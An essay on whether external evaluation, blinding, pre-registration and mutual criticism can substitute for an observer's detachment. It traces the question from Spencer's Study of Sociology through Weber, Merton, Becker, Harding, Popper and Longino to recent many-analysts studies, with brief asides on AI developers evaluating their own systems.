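# Whether external evaluation, blinding and pre-registration can replace an observer's detachment from the group observed

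## Why does it matter that the observer belongs to the group observed?

An observer is detached when the interests of the group under study do not affect his judgement. Detachment is rare because the people who know a group best usually belong to it, depend on it, or want something from it. A citizen who writes about his own country is in this position, and so is a company that tests its own product, as developers of artificial intelligence do. One response is to look for observers whose training or temperament makes them detached. Another is to accept the observers available and change the rules they work under, so that their wishes have less effect on their findings. Blinding, pre-registration and external evaluation are rules of this kind. Whether they can replace detachment depends on how a lack of detachment affects an inquiry, and at which stage.

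The observed group is the people or organisation whose conduct, products or society someone is studying. An interest is anything the observer stands to gain or lose by a finding, including money, standing, loyalty and the survival of a favourite theory. A procedure is a rule of inquiry meant to keep interests from affecting the result, whatever the observer wants. Blinding withholds information that would let the observer's expectations and interests affect the result. If the nurse who scores a patient's recovery does not know whether the patient took the drug or a dummy pill, her hopes for the drug are unlikely to bias the score. Pre-registration means that researchers record their hypotheses, measures and analysis in a dated public plan before they see the data, so that anyone can compare the plan with what they did. External evaluation is assessment by people who do not belong to the organisation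 they assess, though they may still depend on it for money or need its permission to publish.

### Spencer's three difficulties

The classic statement of the problem is *The Study of Sociology* by the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, which ran as magazine articles from April 1872 and became a book in 1873. Spencer argued that a science of society was possible, and devoted about half the book to warning readers how badly most people would do at it.

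In the instalment for October 1872, Spencer sorted the obstacles into three kinds. The first lies in the nature of social facts, which the student has to assemble from many details scattered over space and time because they can't be seen through a telescope or weighed on a scale. For example, anyone could notice that men in advanced societies follow different trades, but it took a long comparison of many transactions, in simpler societies as well as advanced ones, to establish that no king had decreed this arrangement and nobody had planned it.

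The second difficulty lies in the observer's own nature, and is both intellectual and emotional. People trained on simple phenomena have to unlearn some of their habits before they can deal with very complex ones. Emotionally, hardly anyone can study social arrangements with the unconcern of a chemist studying a salt. People look for the evidence they want and miss the rest. Spencer guessed that perhaps one thinking person in ten knows that prejudice is warping his judgement, and that even this person does not allow for it adequately.

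The third difficulty comes from the observer's position, and Spencer thought no other science shared it. The student of society investigates an aggregate "in which he is himself included". Spencer compared him to a single cell in a living body trying to understand the whole body. He meant the comparison seriously, since he held that societies and organisms are both made of parts that live by exchanging services. A citizen survives by filling a place in his society, and doing so gives him the beliefs and sentiments that go with it.

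Spencer's stronger argument was that a social organisation cannot last unless most citizens hold sentiments roughly in harmony with it. The members of any society that survives to be studied will therefore mostly be biased in its favour. On this view the group needs that bias to hold together, so it is more than a lapse by careless people. Because the argument concerns the mass of citizens, it gives a reason to expect detachment to be rare but leaves open whether a few people might achieve it. Spencer came close to this view himself, concluding that the average man cannot cut himself off in thought from race, country and creed at all, and that the exceptional man can do it only "very imperfectly".

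### The five biases

Spencer gave a chapter each to the biases of education, patriotism, class, politics and theology. He complained that education taught English boys to admire vengeance in Greek and Latin epics six days a week and to forgive their enemies on the seventh. To illustrate class bias, he recalled a solicitor who grumbled at dinner that the new County Courts were ruining the profession, without noticing that this meant cheaper justice. Theological bias leads people to judge institutions by how well they fit a creed. Spencer observed that, since creeds differ from place to place, such judgements must be wrong in all cases but one, and probably in all.

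Spencer's best example is political and comes from the historian J. A. Froude. An Irish Catholic prelate told Froude that two million people had died in the famine of 1846, besides those who emigrated, and that the English government was to blame for every death. Froude repeated this to a Protestant lawyer in Dublin, who replied that fewer than five hundred had died. Froude then compared the censuses of 1841 and 1851, allowed for emigration and natural increase, and arrived at about two hundred thousand. Spencer printed this as the true figure, which let readers see how far off each partisan was.

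Modern historians mostly put the deaths near one million, so the estimate based on the census tables was also far off, in the direction that favoured its author's country. This does not prove that patriotism caused the error, because the returns were poor and the allowances uncertain. But Spencer did not discount Froude's arithmetic, even though he called Froude's verdict on the Irish harsh in the same chapter. Spencer was English himself, and he took an English estimate that lay between two extremes to be neutral.

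An observer also cannot correct for patriotism simply by leaning against it, because that requires knowing the size of the bias as well as its direction. Spencer thought that people who struggle against patriotism tend to overshoot into the opposite bias. His example was the critic Matthew Arnold, who held up French institutions as a model to the English while French men of science were founding an association on an English pattern. Spencer suggested that observers could partly avoid the problem by basing their conclusions mainly on comparisons among other societies. But he admitted that even foreign institutions please or offend us according to how much they resemble our own.

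### A correction for astronomers and a discipline for everyone else

Early in the book, Spencer describes how science had already dealt with one kind of imperfect observer. An astronomer who times an event registers it with his finger a little after he sees it. By Spencer's figures, nerve signals travel at between thirty and ninety metres per second, so the delay differs from person to person. Astronomers called this the "personal equation" and corrected for it. Spencer complained that the same careful men gave confident opinions on politics without correcting for themselves at all, although their errors there were enormous.

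Astronomers estimated the delay in an observer's response and corrected for it, rather than looking for an observer who had none. Spencer did not try to build a similar procedure for the study of society, and he could not have copied theirs directly. An astronomer's delay is a small quantity of a single kind, while the bias that patriotism introduces into a judgement has no unit of measurement. Spencer himself said that the discount on testimony must vary with the epoch, the subject and the witness.

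Spencer prescribed mental discipline. The student of society should learn enough of every class of science to acquire its habit of thought. The student learns from logic and mathematics that some conclusions follow necessarily, and gains from physics and chemistry a firm sense of cause and effect, including the proportion between them. Astronomy, geology and above all biology accustom the student to causes that act continuously, combine in great numbers, and have results that depend on circumstances. He thought that studying any one of these alone does harm. Mathematicians, for instance, expect a few definite factors where there are many vague ones. He cited Michel Chasles, an eminent French mathematician who had vouched for forged letters between Newton and Pascal.

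Spencer's remedy is weak. It addresses the intellectual half of the second difficulty but hardly touches the third, since a citizen who has studied biology still belongs to the society he is judging. The Chasles case supports it poorly, because the forgeries gave a Frenchman credit for Newton's discovery, and patriotism would explain the mistake at least as well as too much training in geometry. Spencer himself complained that scientific men's training did not carry over to politics. He could answer that they had trained too narrowly, but he gave no example of anyone whose broader training had made him a fairer judge of his own society. He left the complete removal of the distortions of national feeling to a future in which societies would be less hostile to one another.

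### Cooley on Spencer as an observer

Spencer had certainly studied the sciences as widely as the remedy demands. The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley assessed him in *Reflections upon the Sociology of Herbert Spencer* (1920), a paper he read at the University of Michigan for the centenary of Spencer's birth. Cooley credited *The Study of Sociology* with drawing a generation into the subject, but argued that Spencer was poorly suited, by nature and by education, to observe mankind.

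Part of Cooley's criticism concerns Spencer's method. Assistants gathered the material for Spencer's later sociological works, and Cooley thought they usually followed a definite plan of what Spencer meant to get out of it. Unlike Darwin, who drew his theory from the facts he collected, Spencer started from a theory and collected facts to illustrate it. Belonging to the observed group is only one source of interest among several. If Cooley is right, the one that most damaged Spencer's work was his attachment to his own system, which he would have brought to the study of any society.

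Cooley also held that sympathy is our only direct source of knowledge about other people, and that Spencer had little of it. He quoted Spencer's admission in his *Autobiography* that he was a bad observer of "humanity in the concrete" because he kept drifting into the abstract. Spencer read little history or literature, partly because a nervous complaint limited his attention to about two hours a day. On Cooley's account, then, distance from other people can limit what an observer sees, so an outsider who is free of a group's loyalties may still fail to understand what its members are doing.

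Cooley was not a neutral witness either. He had been an early convert to Spencer's ideas and an early defector from them, and he said he might now fail to do Spencer justice. His evidence is mostly Spencer's descriptions of himself, a biography and contemporary anecdotes. It counts against the idea that wide scientific reading makes someone a good observer of people, but it doesn't refute the argument about the cell and the body, which could be sound even if a poor observer wrote it. Later writers took up the two halves of the problem separately. Sociologists asked how someone could stand outside a group, and some philosophers came to look for objectivity in criticism among many people rather than in any single mind.

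### Wiener's different problem

A second difficulty is often described the same way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener returned to the observer in the last chapter of the original text of *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Some of his friends hoped that the methods of natural science would soon bring similar success to the social sciences. Wiener thought this far too optimistic. He argued that the exact sciences had succeeded where the observer and the phenomenon are only loosely coupled. We are too small to influence the stars, and so large compared with atoms that we care only about their mass effects.

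In the social sciences, observers are tightly coupled to what they observe. Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had investigated would ever be quite the same afterwards. Missionaries who put a language into writing had fixed their own misunderstandings of it as rules. Investigating the stock market is likely to upset it. Social scientists also work with short runs of data, on people who live about as long as they do, and Wiener concluded that their results could never be accurate to more than a very few decimal places. He offered no cure and thought that much would have to be left to narrative historians.

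Spencer's problem is that observers misunderstand the society they study, and Wiener's is that they change it, so that even an accurate record describes something the inquiry helped to make. Either problem can occur without the other. A visiting anthropologist has few of the villagers' loyalties but may disturb the village a great deal. An Englishman writing about Charles I and Cromwell cannot affect either man, but by Spencer's account loyalty to the crown kept generations of English people from understanding what both had done. Blinding an assessor guards against Spencer's problem. Blinding the subjects addresses part of Wiener's, since people who do not know which treatment they are getting cannot adjust their behaviour to it, though they still know that someone is watching.

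### Four points at which interest can enter

Dividing an inquiry into stages, which neither author does, makes it easier to see what a given procedure could do. An observer's interest can affect the choice of question, the measurement, the analysis and the reporting. Spencer's book has an example of each.

Observers choose what to study before they report any facts, and that choice can be biased even if every fact they report is correct. For centuries, historians recorded the doings of kings and paid almost no attention to how people organised their work. Spencer blamed this neglect on people's awe of power.

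An observer's interest in the result affects what they notice and count when measuring. Spencer believed that drunkenness in England had declined for generations. He thought temperance campaigners noticed it more and more because of their cause, and mistook this for an increase in drunkenness.

Analysis can go wrong even when the counts are right. An enthusiast for sanitary reform showed Spencer the death rates of his small town near London and of a poor, low-lying London district, and attributed the whole difference to drainage and ventilation. But well-off people had moved to the town, while destitute and sick people had moved to the district because they could afford nothing better, and many of the extra deaths would have happened wherever those people lived.

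When reporting, the observer decides what to tell. A correspondent with thirty years' experience of leagues and associations wrote to Spencer that these groups bent all facts to their own views, and that "such as cannot be distorted are suppressed". Spencer thought this could happen without dishonesty. He wrote that even men who mean to be truthful readily see convenient facts and do not look hard for the others.

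Blinding mainly affects measurement and sometimes analysis, while pre-registration affects analysis and reporting. An external evaluator might help at any of the four points, depending on what the organisation under assessment allows. Neither blinding nor pre-registration determines which question is asked, and Spencer's examples show how much can depend on that choice. The temperance campaigner and the sanitary reformer both wanted Parliament to act, whereas Spencer, as Cooley noted, favoured extreme laissez-faire. Each story may be accurate, but a reader who favoured sanitary reform would still have asked why so many of the book's examples of warped judgement were reformers.

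## Can an observer step outside the group, and at what cost?

Spencer thought that nobody could detach himself completely from his own society. Most twentieth-century sociologists who took up the problem accepted this but disagreed about what follows. Some readers concluded that observers may as well choose a side, since nobody is detached. The economist Robert Solow, whom the anthropologist Clifford Geertz quoted in 1973, compared this reasoning to saying that surgeons might as well work in a sewer because a perfectly sterile operating theatre is impossible.

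Comparing detachment to a surgeon's cleanliness works only if detachment also comes in degrees and more of it is always better. The second condition may fail, because an observer who keeps away from people may learn much less about them, whereas a surgeon loses nothing by scrubbing.

### Weber on questions and answers

The German sociologist Max Weber asked for detachment in only part of an inquiry. In his 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, he argued that social reality is endlessly detailed, so every description leaves almost everything out. Researchers decide what to keep by how it bears on something they value. A person who valued nothing would have no reason to study the rise of capitalism rather than anything else. Weber therefore accepted that researchers' values determine what they study, as long as they don't also determine the findings. His test was that a sound proof in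 social science should convince a reader in China who has no feeling for the ideals that led a European to the subject.

Weber did not want scholars to be indifferent. He thought they could voice moral judgements as long as they told readers where the facts stopped and the judgements began. He also wrote that a middle position is not a hair's breadth more scientific than an extreme one. By that standard, Froude's famine estimate was no more credible for falling between the prelate's figure and the lawyer's.

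If Weber is right, an observer can be as partisan as he likes when he picks a subject, and needs detachment only while he establishes the finding. But values pass from one stage to the next through concepts. A researcher who wants to know how many people are unemployed has to decide whether to count those who have stopped looking for work, and whatever made him care about unemployment may affect that decision. Weber knew that social scientists build one-sided concepts, and he called it an elementary duty of self-control not to confuse them with ideals. Like Spencer's course of scientific study, this safeguard depends on the researcher himself.

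In a 1917 essay, Weber added that strong convictions can help. An anarchist can make a good legal scholar because he does not share assumptions that other jurists take for granted, and so notices problems in them.

### Strangers and intellectuals

In 1908 the Berlin sociologist Georg Simmel described a stranger who gets his distance from the group from his social position, rather than from a belief as Weber's anarchist does. Simmel had in mind someone who arrives and then stays, such as a trader, and his main historical example was the Jews of Europe. The stranger deals with members of the group every day but has no kin there, owns no land and owes nothing to its factions. Simmel held that this makes him more objective, and by objectivity he meant a combination of nearness and distance, not a lack of involvement. People also tell strangers things they carefully hide from those close to them.

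Simmel's best evidence is the practice of medieval Italian cities, which brought in judges from elsewhere because no citizen was free of family and party ties. City statutes also commonly limited the podestà, the outside magistrate, to a term of six months or a year, restricted his dealings with citizens, and required a review of his conduct before he left. These rules make sense if a stranger's detachment wears off as he settles in. The city also paid his salary, which gave him an interest in what his hosts thought of him.

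Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist working in Germany, thought that intellectuals as a group might be in something like the stranger's position. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) he argued that all political thinking, including the analyst's own, depends on the thinker's place in society, and that conservatives, liberals and socialists each see part of the truth. He hoped that intellectuals could put the parts together, because they come from many classes and their education exposes them to all the contending views. He called them "free-floating", though he meant only that they are less attached than a landowner or a factory worker.

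Storer's *Introduction* to a 1973 collection of papers on the sociology of science briefly describes a logical difficulty in Mannheim's general thesis. Concluding that experience wholly shapes knowledge casts doubt on all knowledge, including that conclusion. Mannheim's defence was that a view from one position can be partial without being false.

The more damaging objection is that intellectuals are also a group, with posts, grants and reputations to protect. In *The Sociologist as Partisan* (1968), the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner suggested that liberal sociologists are more likely to take the side of the poor and the deviant when doing so helps their careers. In his account, young sociologists benefit because an unusual viewpoint gets them noticed. As they succeed, they have more to lose and move closer to official views. A few return to their early sympathies in old age, when further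 honours mean little to them, a pattern Gouldner named after Bertrand Russell. The government agencies and foundations that pay for research want information about the poor, and researchers learn not to examine their funders too closely.

Gouldner offered this as a hypothesis but did not test it. Even if it is correct, it leaves open which questions intellectuals' interests affect. A professor probably has less at stake than either party in a dispute between landowners and manufacturers, and more in a dispute about university funding. The same person can be detached on one question and partisan on another, so nobody can certify a whole class of people as detached in general.

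### Elias on degrees of detachment

In *Problems of Involvement and Detachment* (1956), Norbert Elias argued that the conduct of ordinary adults always lies somewhere between complete involvement and complete detachment, and that social life would break down if people moved too far towards either.

Elias thought that people had become more detached about nature over many centuries. When they believed that somebody intended storms and diseases, they asked what these events meant for them. Once they asked how such things work, they gained some control over them. This made them less afraid, which made it easier to be detached. In relations between nations, Elias thought, people still have little control over what threatens them, so they are afraid, and their fear keeps them from the kind of thinking that might reduce the threat.

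Elias later illustrated the point with a story by Edgar Allan Poe about two brothers whose fishing boat is caught in a whirlpool. One is too frightened to do anything but hold on. The other is in the same danger but calm enough to look around. He notices that cylindrical objects sink more slowly, ties himself to a cask and survives. The story is not evidence, but it shows why Elias would reject the argument that, because nobody is fully detached, detachment is not worth having.

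Elias's scale has no units, however, so it is hard to say who is more detached. He also warned that social scientists who borrow the methods of physics can make their work look detached when its assumptions come from their party or nation. A rigorous method is therefore weak evidence that the observer using it is detached.

### What an observer loses by keeping his distance

Elias also saw that distance limits what an observer can understand. A physicist can understand molecules without knowing how it feels to be an atom, but understanding a human group requires knowing how its members experience it, which an observer can learn only by taking part in group life. Cooley had said much the same about sympathy.

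*Street Corner Society* (1943), by the American sociologist William Foote Whyte, shows what an observer can learn by taking part. Whyte moved to an Italian American district of Boston to study its young men. His guide, a gang leader he called Doc, advised him to ask fewer questions and spend time with people. Whyte later wrote that by sitting and listening he learned the answers to questions he would not have had the sense to ask. Members of a group act on such tacit knowledge without stating it, and often could not state it if asked. A questionnaire is unlikely to uncover it unless its writer already suspects it exists.

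But Whyte became less detached as he gained this knowledge. He had begun by only observing, but came to feel that he was taking part and hardly observing. In one election he voted more than once, under other men's names.

A visitor runs less risk of this but learns different things. In 1939 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal toured the United States to study race relations for the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation that wanted someone from a country with no empire and no history of racial domination. White southerners gave him well-rehearsed speeches about the special history of their region, and white northerners mostly treated race as the South's problem. Their answers are better evidence of how they wanted a foreigner to see them than of what they said to each other. But Myrdal's travelling companions included Ralph Bunche, a Black political scientist, and Arthur Raper, a sociologist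 from the South, who knew much that a Swede could not.

In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton examined two opposing doctrines about who can understand a group. The Insider doctrine holds that members have unique or privileged access to knowledge about their group, and that outsiders are incapable of such knowledge because of their social position. Merton's main example was the call for a Black social science in the United States, but he thought the same reasoning applied to doctrines based on sex, age, religion or nationality. The Outsider doctrine holds that only people free of the group's loyalties can see it accurately.

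Merton replied that everyone holds many social positions at once. A Black woman who practises medicine in Alabama is an insider to several groups and an outsider to many more. If only Black scholars can understand Black Americans, then by the same reasoning only Black women can understand Black women, and the groups can be divided further until each person can study only himself. This defeats the claim that insiders have unique access, but it is weaker against the claim that they have privileged access, because membership might still give a researcher an advantage. Merton thought that insiders and outsiders tend to notice different things, and that knowledge grows when they share what they notice.

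Being an outsider does not guarantee detachment either. Minding the Campus, an American opinion site, recounts Merton's remark that outsiders who convert to a group's doctrine can become more zealous about it than the members.

An observer's access also depends on which side people think he is on. Gouldner pointed out that the officials who make and enforce rules may not want to give information to a sociologist who has openly sympathised with deviants. Simmel's stranger hears secrets because he belongs to no faction, while Whyte saw how the men behaved from day to day because he seemed almost to belong. Someone who keeps aloof from everybody may get neither kind of trust. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer similarly give up some distance for access.

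Solow's comparison therefore needs a qualification. Detachment is worth seeking even though nobody can have all of it, but beyond some point an observer who becomes more detached may lose more in understanding than he gains in fairness. The work can also be divided, with an insider suggesting the questions and explaining what an event meant to those involved, and somebody with no stake in the answer doing the counting.

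### Declaring a side

Myrdal did not think being Swedish made him neutral. In his study, *An American Dilemma* (1944), he argued that values enter social research whether or not the researcher admits them, and do most harm when he hides them. He advised researchers to state their values at the start, as premises, so that readers could see what depended on them. His own premise was the "American Creed", the belief in liberty and equality that he thought most Americans already professed.

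Gouldner considered this sort of confession complacent. A researcher who relies on it assumes that his values are good enough once he has declared them, and that he knows what they are. The reception of Myrdal's own book gives reason to doubt the second assumption. In a review that he wrote in 1944 and published twenty years later, the novelist Ralph Ellison objected that Myrdal treated the lives of Black Americans as little more than a reaction to white pressure. Myrdal made his use of the American Creed clear throughout the book, but the assumption that Ellison objected to was not among his declared premises. A declaration helps readers allow only for the values a researcher knows he has.

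Howard Becker, an American sociologist who studied deviance, argued in *Whose Side Are We On?* (1967) that researchers cannot avoid taking sides. He wanted to explain when people accuse researchers of bias. He divided the people in an institution into superordinates and subordinates, such as police and drug addicts, teachers and pupils, or doctors and patients. Most people assume that those at the top know best, which Becker called the hierarchy of credibility. A researcher who reports the warden's account of a prison therefore attracts little suspicion, while one who takes the prisoners' complaints seriously is likely to be accused of bias.

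Many readers have taken this as a rejection of objectivity. Warren and Garthwaite (2017), for example, wrote that for Becker it was impossible to hide behind scientific objectivity. Martyn Hammersley argued that this kind of reading is mistaken in *Which Side Was Becker On?* (2001). Becker distinguished why people make a charge of bias from whether the charge is true. He also warned against sentimentality, by which he meant refusing to look into something for fear of what one might find. He wrote that whatever side researchers are on, they must work fairly enough that even a belief they particularly favour "could be proved untrue".

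Hammersley's reading is more convincing, because the passages he quotes make little sense if Becker thought objectivity was hopeless. Becker's point about balance was practical. If a researcher interviews the warden to balance the prisoners' account, the warden's superiors will complain that nobody asked them, and so on upwards. A complete picture would require studying the whole of society at once, and Becker did not propose waiting for that. But an incomplete study need not be false. Becker's requirement that a favoured belief be open to disproof applies to the method, whatever the observer feels, so it is close to a procedure in the sense used here, but it has no means of enforcement. As Gouldner noted, Becker admitted that nobody can be sure sociologists will apply their standards impartially.

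Gouldner shared Becker's sympathy for underdogs but asked how a researcher could identify them, since nearly everyone is above somebody and below somebody else. Underdogs also often see themselves through the eyes of respectable society, so a researcher who adopts their viewpoint may end up adopting the dominant one. Gouldner accused Becker's school of enjoying deviants as curiosities. Their work, he wrote, expressed "the romanticism of the zoo curator who preeningly displays his rare specimens" (quoted in Martin O'Brien, *The Deviance of the Zookeepers*, 2013). He added that their studies embarrassed local officials, such as prison wardens and heads of medical schools, but left alone the national agencies that paid for research.

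He did think there was one good reason to study the world from the viewpoint of people with little power. Powerful people tend not to know how much those beneath them suffer, so research from that viewpoint is more likely to find something new. Weber could have accepted this as a reason for choosing a question.

Gouldner also held that two researchers can have the same bias and yet differ in how objective they are. He pointed to the Greek tragedians, who could show the nobility of their Persian enemies. Aeschylus had fought the Persians and was hardly detached, but he wrote a play in which they grieve with dignity. If Gouldner is right, partisans can be more or less fair while remaining partisans, and the fact that everyone has a side does not excuse unfairness. He said little about how an ordinary researcher might learn to do what Aeschylus did.

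### Harding's strong objectivity

The American philosopher Sandra Harding gave a different reason for starting from below. In the early 1990s she argued that the usual scientific checks catch values on which researchers differ, because somebody then has a motive to object, but miss values that all the researchers hold. For example, when almost all scientists were men, review by other men was unlikely to expose an assumption about women that men in general shared. Such an assumption is a shared bias, an error that several observers have in common, so comparing or averaging their findings does not reveal it.

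Harding proposed "strong objectivity", in which researchers start from the lives of people whom the dominant group overlooks and examine their own social position as carefully as their subjects. Someone who starts from the life of a woman doing unpaid housework, for example, will soon ask why official statistics do not count housework as work. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins had described a similar advantage in 1986. Black women who worked as servants in white households saw a good deal of white family life without becoming members of the family. She called this position the "outsider within" and cited Simmel's stranger.

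Harding's proposal faces the objection that Gouldner made to Becker, since researchers still have to decide whose lives to start from. Hammersley (1999), in *Sociology, What's It For?*, observed that few sociologists wish to give a voice to people who sexually abuse children, although society clearly pushes such people to its margins. Sociologists presumably use some theory to decide which marginal people deserve a hearing, so they exercise their own judgement before they have heard anybody. Harding could reply that she asks researchers to start from marginal lives, not to believe whatever marginal people say. This is a reasonable defence of her method as a source of questions, but it doesn't ensure that the answers will be sound.

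Harding's demand that researchers examine themselves is harder to meet. In a 1970 book, Gouldner analysed the assumptions of other sociologists at length but declined to do the same for his own because, in a passage O'Brien quotes, "no man can be his own critic". He added that his views might be a product of his biography and still be valid. Hammersley agreed, but pointed out that Gouldner's case against other sociologists depended on treating the social origins of their work as a mark against it. Gouldner was inconsistent, but he may still have been right that people cannot criticise themselves adequately. If so, people who do not share the researcher's assumptions will have to do much of the examination Harding asks for.

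## Can mutual criticism among interested people do the work of detachment?

If no man can be his own critic, as Gouldner wrote, other people might criticize his work for him, and they would not have to be detached either. A scientist who hopes a rival's theory is wrong has good reason to look for its mistakes. The philosopher Karl Popper based an account of objectivity on this idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His account is the best argument that a procedure can replace detachment.

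In chapter 23 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper argued that science can be objective even though scientists are partial. He was attacking Mannheim's sociology of knowledge, which looked for people whose place in society made them less partial than others. Natural scientists are often passionately attached to their own theories, Popper argued, so if objectivity depended on their impartiality we would have to give it up. He thought physics was objective because physicists publish their theories where anyone may attack them and appeal to observations that other people can repeat. He credited this objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of many scientists, and to the journals, laboratories and congresses that make it possible.

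To show that a careful individual is not enough, Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories and an observatory on his island. Crusoe has unlimited time, writes papers based entirely on observation and experiment, and arrives at the same results as real scientists. Popper still thought Crusoe's science was incomplete, because nobody else can check his results or correct the prejudices that come from his own history, and he never has to explain his work to someone who has not done it. Popper considered Crusoe's correct results almost as accidental as a clairvoyant's would be.

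Crusoe would struggle to find the personal equation, the delay that Spencer praised astronomers for correcting. Astronomers discovered it because their timings disagreed. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant whose timings of stars ran about eight-tenths of a second behind his own. Decades later Friedrich Bessel, a German astronomer, compared experienced observers and found that their timings also differed consistently. Crusoe might notice that his reactions had slowed with age, but he would have no second observer to contradict him.

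The same history shows a limit of mutual criticism that Popper did not discuss. Comparing observers told astronomers only how far they differed from one another. If they had all been half a second late, their timings would have agreed and nobody would have noticed the error. To measure each observer's delay, astronomers eventually built machines that moved an artificial star across the field of view and recorded when it actually crossed the line.

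### What criticism requires

Popper's account leaves it unclear why scientists put up with criticism. Merton (1942) had offered an explanation three years before Popper's book. *The Normative Structure of Science* describes an ethos of science, a set of norms that scientists feel bound by and that their institutions reward and enforce. One of these norms is disinterestedness. As Hillmert (2021) emphasises in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, Merton meant a feature of the institution, not a trait of scientists. He called it a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". A scientist may want fame or money, or want to humiliate a colleague, but he has to pursue these things by publishing work that other experts will inspect.

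Merton's evidence was that fraud seemed to be very rare in science, which he attributed to scrutiny by peers rather than to scientists being unusually honest. But few detected frauds could also mean that the scrutiny was poor. In a 2009 review of surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that about two per cent of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and people probably under-report such misconduct.

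The American philosopher Helen Longino examined what such scrutiny requires. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that a researcher's values can enter through those assumptions without the researcher noticing. In one of her examples, archaeologists can carefully study the same chipped stones from early human sites and still disagree about their use. Those who assume that hunting by men drove human evolution will see hunting tools, while those who start from gathering by women will see implements for digging up and preparing plants.

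Longino concluded that a community is objective to the degree that it exposes such assumptions to criticism, and she set four conditions. There must be recognised places to publish criticism, such as journals and conferences. Critics and authors must share some standards, so that authors have reason to take the criticism seriously. The community's beliefs must change over time when criticism succeeds. And intellectual authority must be shared equally among qualified people, so that a view does not prevail because its holders have more power.

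The case for substituting criticism for detachment can now be written as an argument with four premises:

1. Everyone who investigates a question has interests that can bias the answer, and is bad at noticing this in himself.
2. A person who does not share a bias is more likely to notice its effects, because they conflict with what he expects or finds.
3. The community gives such people the means to object, and makes authors answer them.
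4. For each bias that matters, the community contains somebody who does not share it.

If all this is true, a community can correct errors that its members could not have corrected alone. Spencer would have agreed that individuals could not correct them alone. Longino's conditions describe how a community can give critics a proper hearing, which is difficult but possible. However, the argument depends mostly on the claim that the critics' biases differ. A journal can publish every objection it receives and still receive none to an assumption that all its readers hold. Longino's demand for equal authority helps to keep dissenters in the discussion, but it does not ensure that a community has any.

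### Ten judges who share a bias

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that n judges each estimate the same quantity, and that each judge's error has variance s², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

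s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding judges shrinks the term divided by n but does not change r. With s = 1, the standard deviation of the average (the square root of its variance) is as follows.

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The average of ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent judges, and adding another ninety would hardly help. The ten also look more reliable than they are, because correlated judges disagree with one another less. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the ten judges' average is 0.74, but someone who assumed they were independent and calculated it from the spread of their estimates would typically get about 0.22. Evaluators of AI systems who share training and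 an outlook may have correlated errors too.

A bias that all the judges share is even worse. Averaging does not reduce it, and the formula does not include it, because variance measures scatter and a constant error adds none.

Biases that point in opposite directions can cancel. Froude's two partisans put the Irish famine deaths at two million and at fewer than five hundred, which average to about one million. An observer who took that average would have come much closer to the modern figure than one who dismissed both partisans and trusted Froude, the calm Englishman. This was luck, since nothing forces two partisans to be wrong by equal amounts.

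Criticism differs from averaging because, as Popper would point out, one good argument can refute nine bad opinions. This is a reason to expect a critical community to do better than the results in the table. But someone still has to think of the argument and want to make it, and a bias that all the judges share makes both less likely.

Experiments on reviewers suggest that people criticise research more gently when they like its conclusion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In 1975 Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported that the activists had higher well-being than other students and the other that they had lower. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly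 higher when it reported higher well-being. In 2022 Henning Finseraas and colleagues gave Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of relations between a majority and minorities, and randomised whether its conclusion had left-liberal implications. Those who saw the left-liberal version judged the research design to be better, although the design was the same.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

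Reviewers only judge finished work. A more demanding test of whether researchers' biases differ is to give many of them the same data and question and compare what they do. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues did this with 161 researchers in 73 teams, who tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits.

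The organisers recruited the teams through academic networks, social media and professional associations in 2018. Each team first reproduced a 2014 article by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who had found no effect of immigration on support in 17 countries. *The reliability of replications*, a report on this first stage, says the organisers chose the article partly because it was highly cited and its data and code were freely available. The teams then extended the analysis as they saw fit, using survey waves from 1985 to 2016 and updated immigration figures. Everyone who completed the tasks became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

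The teams estimated how much the probability of supporting a social programme changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates lay near zero, but the tenth percentile was a fall of about seven percentage points and the ninetieth a rise of about five. No two teams made the same major decisions. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify, but these left more than 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

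Korbmacher, Azevedo, Pennington and colleagues (2023), in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, cite a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans and no two teams processed the images in the same way. They conclude that researchers can disagree widely even when they have every reason to be accurate and no incentive to favour a result. Disagreement among researchers is therefore weak evidence that any of them has a stake in the outcome.

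Some of the disagreement arose because the teams were answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. An effect on support for public housing need not match an effect on support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which social scientists have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. The spread of results overstates how much analysts disagree about a precise question, though it fairly represents their disagreement about the questions they often ask.

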